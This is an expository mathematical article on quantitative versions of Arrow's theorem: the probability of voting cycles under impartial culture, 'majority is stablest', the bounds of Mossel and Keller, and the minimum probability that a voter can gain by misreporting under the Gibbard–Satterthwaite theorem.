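A dictatorship elects the wrong candidate only when the machine misrecords the dictator's vote. This makes it the most stable of all neutral rules, which is another form of Arrow's theorem. The district figures follow from a formula in Mossel's 2020 lecture notes. Errors reduce the correlation between a district's true and recorded results to 0.216, and taking the majority of districts reduces it further, to 0.139 for the overall result. Counting by district makes a cycle about two thirds more likely than a direct majority does.

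Nobody would use parity as a voting rule, but it marks the upper end of the range. Every term after the 1 in the formula for neutral rules reduces p, so no neutral rule can produce a cycle more than a quarter of the time. *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions* (Keller, 2018) proved another of Kalai's conjectures, that the same maximum holds for rules that use a different function for each pair. The result requires that each side win in half of all vote combinations for each function, and that extra votes for an alternative never make it lose.

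### Majority is stablest

Dictatorships are more stable than majority voting, so a useful comparison has to exclude rules that depend heavily on one voter. A voter's influence on a pair is the probability that changing their vote changes the group's decision. It equals the total weight on all sets that contain the voter. A dictator's influence is 1. Under majority voting, each voter's influence is about √(2/(πn)), or 8% with 101 voters and 0.08% with a million.

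Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved that no balanced rule in which every voter has little influence can be noticeably more stable than majority. Fix any ρ between 0 and 1 and any small margin. There is then a threshold such that, if every voter's influence is below it, the noise stability of a balanced f is at most

(2/π) · arcsin ρ

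plus the margin. The expression is majority's own limit for a large electorate. At ρ = 1/3 it is 0.216, which makes p at least ¼ · (1 − 0.649), or 8.8%, minus an amount that vanishes as the largest influence shrinks. About 8.8% is therefore a floor under impartial culture, and majority voting attains it. A version of the theorem for two different functions, which Mossel's notes include, extends the floor to balanced rules that do not use the same function for every pair.

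The theorem also settles Kalai's conjecture about equal-power rules, although some of them give voters a lot of influence. Under parity, for example, every voter can always change the result. The proof depends on each voter's weight on small sets, meaning those with at most d members. These weights sum to at most d over all voters, because each set counts once for each of its members. If all n voters have equal weight, each has at most d/n, which approaches zero as the electorate grows.

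The proof replaces the random votes with normal random variables. By the central limit theorem, this barely changes the distribution of a sum in which no single term dominates. Mossel and colleagues extended this result to polynomials in which no single variable has much influence. Their error estimate gets worse when terms multiply many votes together, so they first shrink those terms slightly, which has little effect on noise stability.

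The question then becomes which region containing half of a cloud of normally distributed points keeps the most of its points if every point moves a little at random. Christer Borell had already shown that the best region is everything on one side of a plane through the centre. The rule "elect whoever has the positive vote total" divides the cloud this way.

Other planes through the centre do equally well, and they correspond to weighted majorities. A system that gives some voters twice the weight of others can therefore also reach 8.8%, if each weight is a tiny part of the total. The 2012 paper *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* proves a converse, that low-influence rules close to the limit must be close to weighted majorities.

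O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, recounts that Subhash Khot and colleagues formulated the general conjecture in 2004 while studying how to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An algorithm from 1994 guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of such links. If a separate hypothesis, the Unique Games Conjecture, is true, the majority theorem implies that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more.

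### Biased rules and more than three alternatives

Kalai's formula also covers rules that use different functions f, g and h on the three pairs. The paradox probability is then ¼(1 + E[f(x)g(y)] + E[g(y)h(z)] + E[h(z)f(x)]), where E denotes the average. When all three functions are balanced, a low paradox probability still means they are all close to the same dictator or its reverse.

The argument fails for rules that favour some alternatives over others. A rule that always ranks b last never cycles, even if it has no dictator. Its f is always 1 and its g is always −1, so the average of f(x)g(y) is −1 and the other two averages cancel each other. Both functions have all their weight at level 0, the constant term, whereas neutral rules have no weight there.

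Keller showed that a rule with paradox probability δ is not always within a constant times δ of some rule that never cycles. In Keller's counterexample, a majority decides between b and c, while a beats b or c only with an overwhelming share of the votes. Let η be the small probability that a beats b. The rule differs from one that always ranks a last on a fraction η of vote combinations for each of the two pairs that include a. A cycle in which a beats b also requires b to beat c. But when nearly all voters rank a above b, b tends to be low in their rankings and almost certainly loses to c too. With enough voters, the paradox probability is therefore less than η divided by any fixed number. This is why the general theorems that Mossel and Keller later proved for biased rules have to use a weaker relation between paradox probability and distance from a rule that never cycles.

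The formula also covers only three alternatives. A neutral rule for a longer list is still neutral on any three of its alternatives, so the 8.8% floor still applies, but the true rate can be far higher. Mossel's notes show that, for any number of alternatives, neutral rules in which every voter has little influence do not produce a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other, noticeably more often than majority voting does. The limits for majority, such as a 17.5% chance of no winner with four alternatives and 48.9% with ten, are therefore floors for these rules too.

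Mossel writes that very little is known about which rule is best for complete rankings of four or more alternatives. Under majority voting, the probability that a large random electorate has a Condorcet winner among k alternatives is roughly 1/k. The probability of a complete ranking falls with an exponent proportional to −k^(5/3), much faster than the rate of roughly 1/k! that would hold if finding a winner, then a winner among the rest, and so on were independent events. It falls faster because a Condorcet winner makes a cycle among the remaining alternatives more likely. With four alternatives the effect is still small. The other three form a cycle in 10.3% of the cases with a winner, compared with 8.8% for any three alternatives overall.

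## 2009 to 2012: a minimum paradox rate for every rule that decides pair by pair

### Rules with few cycles and no dictator

A neutral rule that rarely cycles is close to a dictatorship, but a rule that favours one alternative can keep cycles rare without being close to one. Suppose the number of voters is odd and a is the status quo. Alternative b or c beats a only if every voter prefers it to a, and a simple majority decides between b and c. This pairwise rule respects unanimity and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must produce a cycle at some profile.

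Such profiles are extremely rare. In any cycle, a must lose to one of its rivals, say c, which requires all n voters to rank c above a. This has probability 2⁻ⁿ. To complete the cycle, b must also win a majority against c, but each voter who ranks c above a has only a one in three chance of ranking b above c. The paradox probability is therefore at most 0.471ⁿ, which is less than 1 in 10³³ for 101 voters.

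All 101 voters in this group have equal power and none is anything like a dictator, so equal power alone does not guarantee the 8.8% minimum paradox rate for large electorates. That minimum also requires each alternative in every pair to win half the time.

Distance from dictatorship is therefore the wrong measure for pairwise rules in general. The status quo rule rarely cycles because it is almost identical to a rule that never cycles, the one that always ranks alternative a first. A general theorem has to measure the distance to the nearest rule that never cycles, which requires a complete list of such rules.

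### Every pairwise rule that never cycles

Mossel found the complete list for voters who rank without ties. Each rule on it divides the alternatives into blocks and puts the blocks in a fixed order that no vote can change. What happens inside a block depends on its size:

- In a block of three or more, one voter is a dictator, and the group copies either that voter's ranking or its exact reverse.
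- In a block of two, any function of the votes on that pair can decide, including majority.
- A block of one needs no decision.

With four alternatives, for example, a group could always rank a and b above c and d, and settle the order within each pair by majority.

With three alternatives, a pairwise rule that never produces a paradox must be one of three kinds. It has a dictator or a voter whose ranking it always reverses, it always puts one particular alternative first or last and orders the other two in any way, or it always returns the same ranking. For three voters, 1,536 of the 16.8 million possible pairwise rules never produce a paradox, or about one in 11,000. Mossel points out that every such rule either has a dictator over some of the alternatives or fixes the order of some of them in advance.

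The proof that the list is complete uses the recipe for building a cycle from two pivotal voters. Suppose a rule on three alternatives never cycles. If the votes can affect at least two of the pairs, each of those pairs has a pivotal voter. The same single voter must be pivotal for both, since otherwise the recipe would produce a cycle, and checking the possible rules for one voter leaves only those on the list. If the votes can affect at most one pair, the other two results are fixed, and avoiding a cycle forces some alternative to the top or bottom. For longer lists of alternatives, Mossel adds them one at a time. A new alternative either has a fixed place between two blocks or sometimes beats and sometimes loses to members of one block. In the second case it joins that block, which must have a dictator if it then has three or more members.

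### Mossel's theorem

The distance between two rules is the probability that they give different results on a random profile. A rule is ε-far from the list if its distance from every rule on the list is at least ε. In 2009, Mossel proved that, under impartial culture, every pairwise rule for three alternatives that is ε-far from the list has a paradox probability of at least

δ(ε) = exp(−C/ε²¹),

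where C is a fixed positive constant. For k alternatives, the same minimum applies to rules that are k²ε-far from the list.

The formula does not depend on the number of voters. Arrow's theorem alone gives a minimum paradox rate of 6⁻ⁿ for three alternatives and n voters, which would allow a group to make cycles as rare as it liked by adding voters. By Mossel's theorem, adding voters can do this only if the rule also gets closer and closer to one on the list, as the status quo rule does.

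The converse is easy to prove. A rule that differs from one on the list at a fraction ε of profiles can cycle only at those profiles, so its paradox probability is at most ε. Sampling is a valid test in principle, because a pairwise rule that almost never produces a cycle on random profiles must be close to one that never cycles. The number of profiles needed depends on δ.

The extension from three alternatives to k applies the three-alternative theorem to each triple. If a rule for k alternatives rarely cycles, it rarely cycles on any three of them, so on each triple it is close to a rule on the list. The nearby rules for different triples agree on any pair the triples share, because two different functions that are each constant or a dictatorship disagree on at least half of all vote combinations. The group's function for a pair can therefore be close to only one such function. The factor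 k² allows for the errors that accumulate over the k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

For three alternatives, the proof splits into three cases, depending on which voters have influence on which pairs. A voter counts as influential on a pair if their influence on it exceeds a small fixed threshold. If some voter is influential on two pairs, then either nobody else is influential on any pair, or two different voters are influential on two different pairs. If no voter is influential on two pairs, one can replace the votes with normal random variables.

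### Two influential voters

Suppose voter 1 has influence of at least ε on a against b, and voter 2 has influence of at least ε on b against c, so each is pivotal on their pair with probability at least ε. Both must be pivotal at the same profile to produce a cycle. If the two events were independent, this would happen with probability at least ε². But each voter's votes on the two pairs have a correlation of −1/3, so the events might occur together less often.

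Reverse hypercontractivity limits how well they can do so. This is an inequality that Christer Borell published in 1982. The ordinary hypercontractive inequality puts an upper limit on how often two unlikely events can coincide when they depend on correlated votes, and Borell's inequality puts a lower limit on it. When the correlation is −1/3, two events that each have probability at least ε occur together with probability at least

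ε^(2/(1 − 1/3)) = ε³.

The paradox rate has a lower limit because a voter's ranking of one pair does not fully determine their ranking of the next. A voter who ranks a above b still has a one in three chance of ranking b above c. This alone would give a limit that shrinks as voters are added, but Borell's inequality gives one that depends only on the probabilities of the two events, not on the number of voters or how complex the events are.

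The exponent 3 cannot be smaller. An example takes one event to be an unusually large majority for a over b, and the other to be an equally unusual majority for b over c. Voters who prefer a to b are less likely to prefer b to c, and when the events are rare, the probability of both is close to ε³, apart from logarithmic factors.

Once voters 1 and 2 are both pivotal and everyone else's ranking is fixed, at least one of the two voters' 36 pairs of rankings produces a cycle. The probability of a paradox is therefore at least ε³/36. In a majority vote among three voters, every voter has an influence of 1/2, so the minimum is 1/288, or 0.35%, compared with a true rate of 5.6%.

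This argument weakens as the electorate grows, so large electorates require a different method. In a majority vote among a million people, each voter's influence is about 0.08%, and the bound ε³/36 is about 1 in 70 billion, although the true paradox rate is still 8.8%.

### No influential voter

In the second case, no voter is influential on more than one pair. Mossel starts from the three averages in Kalai's formula, such as E[f(x)g(y)]. A strong form of the "majority is stablest" theorem shows that, apart from a small error, each average is at least its value for threshold rules, in which an alternative wins if its votes exceed a fixed number. The thresholds are set so that each alternative wins each pair as often as it does under the original rule. For neutral rules, the thresholds are simple majorities and the minimum paradox rate is the familiar 8.8%, apart from the small error.

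It remains to show that threshold rules cannot avoid cycles unless they nearly always put one alternative first or last. Mossel replaces the vote totals with normal variables that have the same correlations, then applies reverse hypercontractivity twice. Unless some alternative is first or last with probability at least 1 − ε, there is a direction for the cycle in which each of the three required results has probability at least ε/2. The first application shows that two of these results occur together with probability at least (ε/2)³. The third is more strongly correlated with this combined event than with either result alone, so the second application has an exponent of 6 instead of 3, and all three results occur together with probability at least (ε/2)¹⁸.

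For actual votes, the corresponding minimum is a constant times ε²⁰. Replacing votes with normal variables introduces an error, and to keep it below ε²⁰, the proof needs an influence threshold of about exp(−C/ε²⁰), with a further logarithmic factor in the exponent. Any voter above this threshold counts as influential. If two voters exceed it on different pairs, the first case applies, and its minimum is the cube of the threshold, divided by 36. This gives the much smaller exp(−C/ε²¹), where the extra power of ε absorbs the logarithmic factor.

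### One influential voter

In the remaining case, which includes dictatorships, one voter has influence on at least two pairs and everybody else has very little influence on any. Mossel splits the profiles into six groups, one for each possible ranking by the influential voter. Within each group, the other n − 1 voters follow a rule in which nobody has much influence, so the argument with normal variables applies.

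If the rule for any of the six groups often cycles, the whole rule cycles at least a sixth as often. Otherwise, for each ranking the influential voter might hold, the rule nearly always puts a particular alternative first or last. Mossel then removes the exceptions by replacing every nearly constant function with a constant one. The new rule never cycles, so it is on the list, and it differs from the original on only a small fraction of profiles.

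### Keller's cubic bound

Mossel expected the true minimum to be a fixed power of ε, and it is. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, proved that every pairwise rule that is ε-far from the list has a paradox probability of at least

δ(ε) = C · (ε/k²)³,

where C is again a fixed constant that does not depend on the number of voters or alternatives.

The new part of the proof concerns rules in which at least one pair has a nearly constant result. Suppose that a nearly always comes last. The paradox probability is exactly

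P(a beats b and b beats c) + P(a beats c and c beats b) − P(a beats b and a beats c).

This can be checked by looking at which rivals a beats. If a beats only b, there is a cycle exactly when b beats c, and the first term counts it. If a beats only c, there is a cycle exactly when c beats b, and the second term counts it. If a beats both, there is no cycle, and the third term cancels the 1 that the first two terms together contribute.

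Votes for a against b and for a against c are positively correlated, so a's two unlikely wins tend to occur together, and the subtracted term might cancel most of the rest. Keller bounds this term from above with ordinary hypercontractivity and the others from below with reverse hypercontractivity. If each of a's wins has probability ε, the subtracted term is at most ε^(3/2). If b and c are also evenly matched and ε is extremely small, each of the other terms is at least about half of ε^(9/8), which is much larger than ε^(3/2).

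A threshold rule shows that the exponent 3 is correct. Suppose 10,000 voters use a rule that nearly always ranks b first, c second and a last. It always puts b above a. For c to beat b, or a to beat c, it requires about 5,094 votes, which each happens about 3% of the time. This rule is 3% away from the list, because always ranking b above c, or always ranking c above a, would make cycles impossible.

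A cycle requires both challengers to win. Voters who put c above b tend not to put a above c, so for large electorates a formula in Keller's paper gives a cycle in at most about 0.016% of profiles, compared with 0.09% if the two results were independent. As ε shrinks, the paradox probability of such rules falls like ε³ times a logarithmic factor, so no general minimum can be much larger than a multiple of ε³. This ruled out a minimum proportional to ε², a possibility Keller had raised in earlier work.

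Rules like this one come close to violating Arrow's conditions on every pair, and one of its pairs is completely fixed. Keller therefore used a second measure of distance. For each pair, take the fraction of vote combinations on which the group's function differs from the nearest constant function or dictatorship, and let ε be the smallest of these fractions. The minimum paradox probability is then a constant times ε raised to the power

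9(√L + 1/3)² / (8L), where L = log₂(1/ε).

The exponent tends slowly to 9/8 as ε shrinks. It is 1.43 when ε is 1% and still 1.30 when ε is one in a million. When every pair is open to some extent, the paradox probability is thus almost proportional to the distance, as it is for neutral rules.

The status quo rule has an ε of 2⁻ⁿ, the smallest value above zero. Keller's minimum is then roughly a constant times 0.458ⁿ, close to the upper bound of 0.471ⁿ. Keller had conjectured that no rule for three alternatives that meets Arrow's conditions on every pair cycles less often than the status quo rule. If so, such rules cannot achieve the rate of 6⁻ⁿ that Arrow's theorem allows.

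### How large the proved minimum is

These results do not show that cycles are common. Mossel's paper does not give a value for C in exp(−C/ε²¹). If C were 1, the minimum paradox probability for a rule 10% away from the list would be exp(−10²¹). The elementary minimum of 6⁻ⁿ is larger than this for electorates of fewer than about 5 × 10²⁰ voters, which is tens of billions of times the population of the Earth.

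Keller's formula looks far better, but its constant is extremely small. The estimates with hypercontractivity work only when some pair is within about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of a constant result, because in one case the proof compares powers of ε with exponents of 1.12606 and 1.12706. The lower bound's exponent slowly approaches 9/8 as ε shrinks, and reaches 1.12606 only at about that value of ε. The proof therefore gives a usable minimum, ε³/50,000, only for rules within 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰³ of the list. For rules farther away, Keller takes the minimum from Mossel's theorem, which gives exp(−C′ · 2¹⁰⁵⁰⁰⁰⁶³), where C′ is Mossel's constant. Two different pairwise rules differ on at least one vote combination for some pair, so with n voters the distance between them is at least 2⁻ⁿ. The usable formula can therefore apply only if there are more than 500,003 voters, and then only to rules that are almost indistinguishable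 from one on the list.

Mossel also proved a variant with a reasonable constant, which depends on the number of voters. Let ε be below 1/324. A pairwise rule for three alternatives whose paradox probability is less than

ε³/(36n³)

is within 10ε of the list. The proof avoids normal variables by setting the influence threshold at ε/n. If two different voters exceed it on different pairs, the two-voter argument gives this minimum directly. Otherwise, the remaining influences on the relevant pairs add up to at most ε, so the group's functions there are close to constants or to functions of a single voter.

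With 100 voters and ε = 0.003, every rule more than 3% away from the list must cycle with probability at least 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ divided by 36 million, or 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. This minimum is far higher than 6⁻¹⁰⁰, but a committee that voted once a second could still wait 42 million years for a cycle. With a million voters, the minimum falls to 7.5 × 10⁻²⁸.

The table compares the minimums for three alternatives and 100 voters, except for the last row, which gives a limit for large electorates.

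| Source of the minimum | Rules it covers | Minimum paradox probability |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's theorem alone | All pairwise rules not on the list | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷⁸ |
| Mossel, any number of voters | More than 3% from the list | About exp(−10³²), if C = 1 |
| Keller, any number of voters | More than 3% from the list | exp(−C′ · 2¹⁰⁵⁰⁰⁰⁶³) |
| Mossel, dependent on n | More than 3% from the list | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
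| Majority is stablest | Balanced rules in which every voter has little influence | 8.8% |

The enormous gap between the last row and the others is partly real, because biased rules can cycle much less often than balanced ones. The threshold rule with 10,000 voters, for example, is 3% away from the list and has a rate of at most about 0.016%. The rest of the gap comes from the methods of proof. Keller conjectures that threshold rules cycle least often among all rules with the same winning rates on each pair. If that is right, the true minimum for rules 3% away from the list is much closer to one in ten thousand than to any of the general minimums in the table.

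Mossel expected that a better comparison between votes and normal variables would improve δ dramatically. Eldan, Mikulincer and Raghavendra (2022), in *Noise stability on the Boolean hypercube via a renormalized Brownian motion*, found one for the basic theorem that majority is stablest. If no voter's influence exceeds κ, the error in the original proof shrinks roughly like 1/log(1/κ), while theirs shrinks like a power of κ. At the correlation of 1/3 that matters for cycles, the power is 2/81. Leaving constants aside, an error of one in a million then requires influences below about 10⁻²⁴³, compared with about 10 to the power of minus seven million under the original estimate. Eldan and colleagues did not derive a new bound for Arrow's theorem, whose proof needs a version of this theorem for two different functions, and they left extensions to more general versions open.

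### What the theorem assumes

Mossel and Keller both assume that voters rank without ties. If voters can be indifferent, more rules never cycle. Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that a rule can then follow one voter wherever that voter has a strict preference and let the others decide where that voter is indifferent.

The theorem also requires the voters to be independent, but their rankings need not be uniformly random. *On reverse hypercontractivity* (2011) extends it to any distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability, with a minimum paradox rate that depends on the distribution.

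The most important assumption is IIA. The Borda count never cycles and is far from every rule on the list, but it does not contradict the theorem because it is not a pairwise rule. The computer scientist Noam Nisan argued for instead requiring a transitive result and asking how often a rule violates IIA. One can measure this by drawing a random profile, and then a second one in which every voter keeps the same preference between a and b but everything else is redrawn at random. A rule that satisfies IIA always gives a and b the same order in both. For other rules, η is the largest probability, over all pairs, that the order changes.

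Mossel's 2020 lecture notes derive a minimum for η from the theorem on cycles. From a transitive rule F, they define a pairwise rule G that puts a above b if F does so in most of the profiles with the same votes on that pair. F and G disagree on any one pair with probability at most η, so they disagree on at least one pair with probability at most k²η/2. Since F never cycles, G can cycle only where F and G disagree. If k²η/2 is less than δ, G must be close to the list, and so must F. A transitive rule that is far from the list therefore has an η of at least about 2δ/k², which is as tiny as δ.

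For the Borda count, the true rate is much higher. With three alternatives and a large electorate under impartial culture, the margin between the Borda scores of a and b in one profile has a correlation of 8/9 with the margin in the other, so the order of a and b changes about 15% of the time. The corresponding G is, in effect, majority voting. Majority voting cycles in 8.8% of profiles and the Borda count never does, so their group rankings disagree in at least 8.8% of profiles.

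Keller left open a more general theorem that would cover rules with both defects by relating how often a rule cycles to how far it is from satisfying IIA. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) uses the name "Quantitative Arrow's Theorem" for a different kind of result. The paper scores how well a rule satisfies IIA and unanimity at each profile, and proves that only a dictatorship has a perfect IIA score and a positive unanimity score at every profile. This restates Arrow's theorem in terms of scores and sets no minimum on how often a rule fails.

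## 2008 to 2015: how often one voter can gain by misreporting

A rule that returns only a winner cannot produce a cycle, but a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. For each rule it covers, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that at least one profile is manipulable. Between 2008 and 2015, mathematicians and computer scientists proved much higher lower bounds on the probability that a profile is manipulable under impartial culture. Much of the interest came from a debate about whether the difficulty of computing a manipulation could protect elections.

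### Computation as a defence

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule could be safe in practice if profitable lies were too hard to find. They constructed a rule for which finding one is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Bartholdi and James Orlin then proved the same for single transferable vote, an established method that repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places.

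Faliszewski and Procaccia's *AI's War on Manipulation* (2010) surveys more than two decades of this work, most of it by AI researchers. It illustrates the danger with an election in which many voters misreport at once and the least favoured option wins.

This defence is weak because NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. A rule can be very hard to manipulate at a few contrived profiles and easy to manipulate at all the others. From 2006 onwards, several papers found that manipulation is often easy at random profiles, but they covered only particular families of rules and mostly dealt with coalitions. It remained possible that under some cleverly designed rule, a single voter could almost never gain by misreporting, or that a profitable misreport would almost always be hard to find.

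With three alternatives, a voter has only five false rankings to choose from and can try them all, so computation is no obstacle to misreporting. With 20 alternatives, there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, too many to try one by one.

### Manipulation power

Friedgut and colleagues measured a voter's opportunities by imagining one who lies at random. The manipulation power of voter i, written Mᵢ, is the probability that a random false ranking by voter i is profitable at a random profile. The profile and the false ranking are both uniformly random. (The draw can produce the true ranking, which counts as a failure.)

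In a plurality election with three voters and three alternatives, the alternative with the most first places wins. In this example, voter 1's favourite wins any tie. A voter can gain only when all three voters have different favourites, which has probability 2/9, and voter 1's favourite then wins. If voter 2 ranks that alternative last, which happens half the time, voter 2 prefers voter 3's favourite and can elect it by ranking it first. A third of all rankings put it first, so voter 2's manipulation power is 2/9 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/27. Voter 3 has the same power and voter 1 has none, so the total is 2/27, or 7.4%.

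The share of manipulable profiles is larger, at 1/6, because a profile counts as manipulable if even one lie by one voter succeeds. In general, this share is at least the total manipulation power divided by n.

For three alternatives, Friedgut and colleagues proved that if a rule is ε-far from every dictatorship, and each alternative wins at least a fraction ε of profiles, then

M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ ≥ C · ε⁶,

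where C is a positive constant that does not depend on the number of voters. For neutral rules the minimum improves to C′ · ε², with a different constant. At least one voter must therefore have a manipulation power of at least Cε⁶/n. Three of the four authors had published the neutral case in 2008.

### From misreports to cycles

The proof turns a voting rule under which misreporting rarely benefits a voter into a pairwise rule that rarely cycles, and then applies the quantitative Arrow theorem. The first step is to show that, under such a voting rule, the choice between a and b depends little on where voters rank c.

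Suppose every voter's preference between a and b is fixed, so each voter can only choose whether to rank c above both, between them or below both. If one voter moves c down and the winner changes from a to another alternative t, then one of the two profiles is manipulable. If the voter's original ranking has t above a, the voter gains by moving c down. If it has a above t, so does the new ranking, because moving c down does not change the order of a and b and cannot put c above a. A voter who holds the new ranking would then gain by submitting the original one.

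If there are no manipulable profiles, moving c down therefore never changes the winner when that winner is a or b. If a won in one profile and b won in another with the same votes between a and b, we could build a third profile by giving each voter the lower of c's two positions. Either profile can be turned into the third by only moving c down, so both a and b would have to win there. This is impossible, so once the votes between a and b are fixed, at most one of the two can win.

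For a rule with some manipulable profiles, let D be the probability that, of two random profiles with the same votes between a and b, the first elects a and the second elects b. Friedgut and colleagues proved that D is at most six times the total manipulation power. They used an inequality that Theodore Harris published in 1960. It implies that two sets of profiles overlap at least as much as they would if they were independent, provided that moving c down never takes a profile out of either set. The profiles where a wins and those where b wins do not overlap, so many such moves must take a profile out of one of these sets, and each of those moves gives a profitable lie. The factor of six arises because a random lie keeps the voter's order of a and b with probability 1/2, and then puts c in any given position with probability 1/3.

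The next step is to build a pairwise rule G from the original rule F. G ranks a above b if F elects a more often than b among all profiles with the same votes on that pair. Suppose F elects a at some profile. If a is also the more frequent winner against both b and c, then G ranks a above both and there is no cycle. G can therefore cycle only at profiles where F elects the less frequent winner of some pair.

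Such profiles are rare when D is small. For given votes between a and b, let p and q be the probabilities that F elects a and b. The less frequent winner has probability min(p, q), whose square is at most pq, and pq averages to D over all votes on the pair. F therefore elects the less frequent winner of a given pair with probability at most √D. There are three pairs, so G cycles with probability at most 3√D, where D is now the largest of the three pairs' values.

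G also cannot be close to a rule that never cycles, because F would then be close to one of the excluded rules. For example, if G nearly always ranked a first, F would nearly always elect a, and if G nearly always copied voter 1's ranking, F would nearly always elect voter 1's favourite. By Keller's version of the quantitative Arrow theorem, G therefore cycles with probability at least a constant times ε³. Since D is at most six times the total manipulation power, 3 · √(6 · total) must be at least this large, and squaring gives the ε⁶ in the theorem. For neutral rules, Kalai's minimum probability of a cycle is proportional to ε, which gives ε².

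For plurality with a large electorate, the corresponding G is essentially majority voting, which cycles in 8.8% of profiles. So by this argument the total manipulation power is at least (0.088/3)²/6, or about 1 in 7,000, however many voters there are. The actual total is considerably larger, since it grows roughly like √n.

For rules that are not neutral, the constant is extremely small because the proof squares Keller's constant, which is already tiny. Friedgut and colleagues therefore also use Mossel's bound to derive a minimum that depends on the number of voters. This minimum is proportional to ε⁶/n⁶, with a constant they put at about 10⁻⁸. With 1,000 voters and ε = 0.1, it is about 10⁻³², and multiplying out the steps of their proof gives an even smaller number.

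### Two voters, and some familiar rules

Friedgut and colleagues conjectured that a similar theorem holds for any number of alternatives, with a minimum that shrinks only polynomially as alternatives are added. They could extend the construction of G to more alternatives, but not the argument about moving c. That argument works only when c is the sole alternative that voters can move up or down relative to a and b. With four or more alternatives, those other than a and b can also change places among themselves.

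Shahar Dobzinski and Ariel Procaccia proved a version for two voters and any number k of alternatives. They assumed that an alternative never wins if both voters prefer the same other alternative to it. If such a rule is ε-far from dictatorship, a random lie succeeds with probability at least ε/k⁸, a bound of about 1 in 650,000 for four alternatives and ε = 0.1. They suggested that induction on the number of voters might extend the result.

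Mossel and Rácz explain why their assumption makes it harder to reduce a large election to a two-voter one. The natural way to do this is to fix everyone else's ballots. But even if the original rule never elects an alternative that all voters rank below another, the resulting two-voter rule may elect one that both remaining voters rank below another. The fixed ballots could favour b so strongly that b wins although both remaining voters prefer a.

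Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer (2008) kept the approach of Friedgut and colleagues, but restricted the rules. For a fixed number of alternatives, they showed that a random lie by a random voter succeeds with probability at least a constant divided by n, provided that the rule meets five conditions:

- It treats all voters alike.
- Every alternative can win.
- Replacing each ballot with the same number of copies does not change the winner.
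- Adding one ballot for each possible ranking does not change the winner.
- Certain outcomes survive when a small fraction of the voters switch to a particular ranking.

The last condition is technical, but the Borda count, plurality, single transferable vote and several methods based on pairwise majorities meet all five conditions. The result covers many of the rules that people use or propose. It does not show how the minimum depends on the number of alternatives, so it cannot be used to judge whether a long list of alternatives makes useful lies hard to find.

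### Where three outcomes meet

In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, whose proof first circulated in 2009, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2018) found a different method for neutral rules with k alternatives, where k is at least four. They treated the profiles as points in a network and linked two profiles if they differed in only one voter's ranking. A voting rule divides this network into k regions, one for each possible winner.

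A manipulable profile must lie on a border between regions, because the lie has to change the winner. But border profiles can be harmless, as they all are in a majority vote between two alternatives. Where three regions meet, a manipulable profile must exist if changes by just two voters can produce three different winners and each of them can affect the winner. Fixing all the other ballots then leaves a two-voter rule to which the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. The proof therefore has to show that many such meeting places exist.

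If the rule is far from depending on one voter alone, some voter often changes the winner from a to b, and a different voter often changes it from c to d. Because the rule is neutral, these four alternatives can be chosen to be different. Isaksson and colleagues connect every link on the border between a and b to every link on the border between c and d by a path of links. Along the path, the two profiles at the ends of a link change together, one voter at a time. These changes preserve every voter's order of a and b in the first half of the path, and of c and d in the second half.

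The path starts with the winners a and b and ends with c and d, so the winners must change somewhere. Suppose that in the first half one profile's winner changes from a to b. The voter whose ranking changed has the same preference between a and b before and after, so that voter can gain by reporting one of the two rankings when the other is true. If a third alternative wins instead, three regions meet and a manipulable profile is close by. The same reasoning covers the second half and the step in the middle.

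Every path therefore leads to a manipulable profile. If there were only a few of these profiles, each would have to serve a huge number of paths, and Isaksson and colleagues limit how many it can serve. For neutral rules that are ε-far from every rule that depends on one voter, they obtain a share of manipulable profiles of at least

ε² / (2n³ · k⁶ · (k!)²).

Each of the two borders contributes a factor of ε/n, and the paths contribute another 1/n because their length grows with the number of voters. The factor (k!)² arises because the manipulable profile may differ from the path in two voters' rankings, each of which has k! possibilities.

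That factor would defeat the purpose of studying long lists of alternatives. Isaksson and colleagues removed it by building their paths from smaller steps, most of which swap two neighbouring alternatives in one voter's ranking. Their main theorem gives a minimum of

ε² / (10⁴ · n³ · k³⁰).

It also shows that, in this share of profiles, some voter can gain by rearranging only four adjacent alternatives in their ranking. With 20 alternatives, there are 17 such blocks and 23 ways to rearrange each, so the voter needs to check at most 391 false rankings rather than all 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

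### Removing neutrality

The restriction to neutral rules is serious because a rule often cannot treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike. Suppose that 1,000 voters split into four groups of 250, with the rankings abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, each listed from best to worst. Now rename a as b, b as c, c as d and d as a. The set of ballots is unchanged, although different voters now cast them, so a rule that treats voters alike must elect the same alternative. A neutral rule must instead elect the renamed winner, which is a different alternative. No rule for 1,000 voters and four alternatives can therefore meet both requirements. Plurality can be neutral if voter 1's favourite wins ties, but this gives voter 1 a small advantage.

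Some rules favour certain alternatives on purpose. Mossel and Rácz give the example of a search engine that merges rankings of web pages from several sources but excludes adult pages in child-safe mode. Ballots can also list people who cannot take office. In Philadelphia, a candidate who was not a lawyer ran for a judicial post open only to lawyers, and a dead man received 828 votes in a 2010 election for the New York State Senate.

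Mossel and Rácz proved the conjecture of Friedgut and colleagues in full, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2015. Without neutrality, one can no longer choose four different alternatives for the two borders. For example, voter 1 might often change the winner from a to b, and voter 2 from a to c, while no other border is large. The paths between borders then fail, because they need two pairs of alternatives that don't overlap.

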